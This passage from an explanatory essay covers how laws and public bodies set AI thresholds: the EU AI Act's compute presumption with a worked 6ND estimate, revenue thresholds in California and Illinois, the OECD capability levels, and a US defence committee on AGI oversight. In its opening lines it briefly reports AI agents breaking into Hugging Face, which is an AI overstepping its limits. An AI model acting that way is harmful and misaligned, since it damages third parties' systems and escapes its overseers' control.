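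Outside experts can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold either. METR, for example, was uncertain about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Harm can also begin before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the company classified Astra as Critical.

### Triggers in law

Legislators need rules that courts can apply, and they have mostly avoided the question of human-level AI. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". These include models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced existing models rather than with people. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

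Developers can estimate that number before they start. A common approximation for the operations needed is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion such values, trained on 15 trillion word fragments, needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and falls just below the line. With 17 trillion it needs $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ and falls just above. Nobody thinks that the extra data makes the second model dangerous.

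An arbitrary line can still work. An insurer can use a birthday to mark middle age because age tracks health reasonably well and everybody can check it. Computing power is also fairly easy to check, at least for the developer, but its relation to ability keeps changing. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, then in four years a developer could match a model at today's line with a sixteenth of the operations, and the law wouldn't presume that the new model posed systemic risk. The Act allows for this by letting the European Commission change the line and designate models that fall below it, but these decisions require some of the judgement that the number was supposed to avoid.

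Other laws combine computing power with revenue. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same kinds of thresholds. Revenue is easy to audit and shows fairly well which companies can afford to comply. But it predicts danger less well than computing power does, for much the same reason that $100 billion in profits was a poor definition of AGI. A small company with a very capable model and no customers would escape the additional duties.

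Legislators and companies can plan around dates, revenue or computing power, which are easy to check but only loosely related to what AI can do. They can also plan around capabilities, such as an automated coder or a Critical level in cybersecurity. These are much closer to what people are worried about, but someone has to judge when AI has reached them. It makes sense to use both, with an easily checked number to pick out whose models deserve a closer look and expert testing to determine what the developer must do next. The European law works partly this way, since developers above its threshold can argue that their model poses no systemic risk.

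### Public bodies that still use human level

Some public bodies still use human level as a reference point. In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published AI capability indicators to help governments see how AI compares with people. They cover nine areas, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and the handling of objects. Each area has five levels, and the fifth represents the full range of human ability.

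In that first version, the OECD placed the AI of the time at level 2 or 3 in every area. Those ratings predate GPT-5 and Astra, so they are a poor guide to AI in late 2026, but the design has held up better. An education ministry can look at language and ignore robotics, and nobody has to combine the nine ratings into a single score. The top of each scale still depends on a description of human ability, so the difficulties of choosing which humans and which tasks arise on all nine scales. They matter less here because no payment or legal duty depends on a system reaching level 5.

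The United States has gone further and made AGI a subject of defence planning. In the defence authorisation law for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must prepare policy for AI more advanced than anything the military now uses, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It has to consider which technical routes might lead there, how far rival countries have got, and how people could remain able to override such systems. It can study all of these without deciding what counts as AGI, and it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, whether or not AGI has arrived by then.
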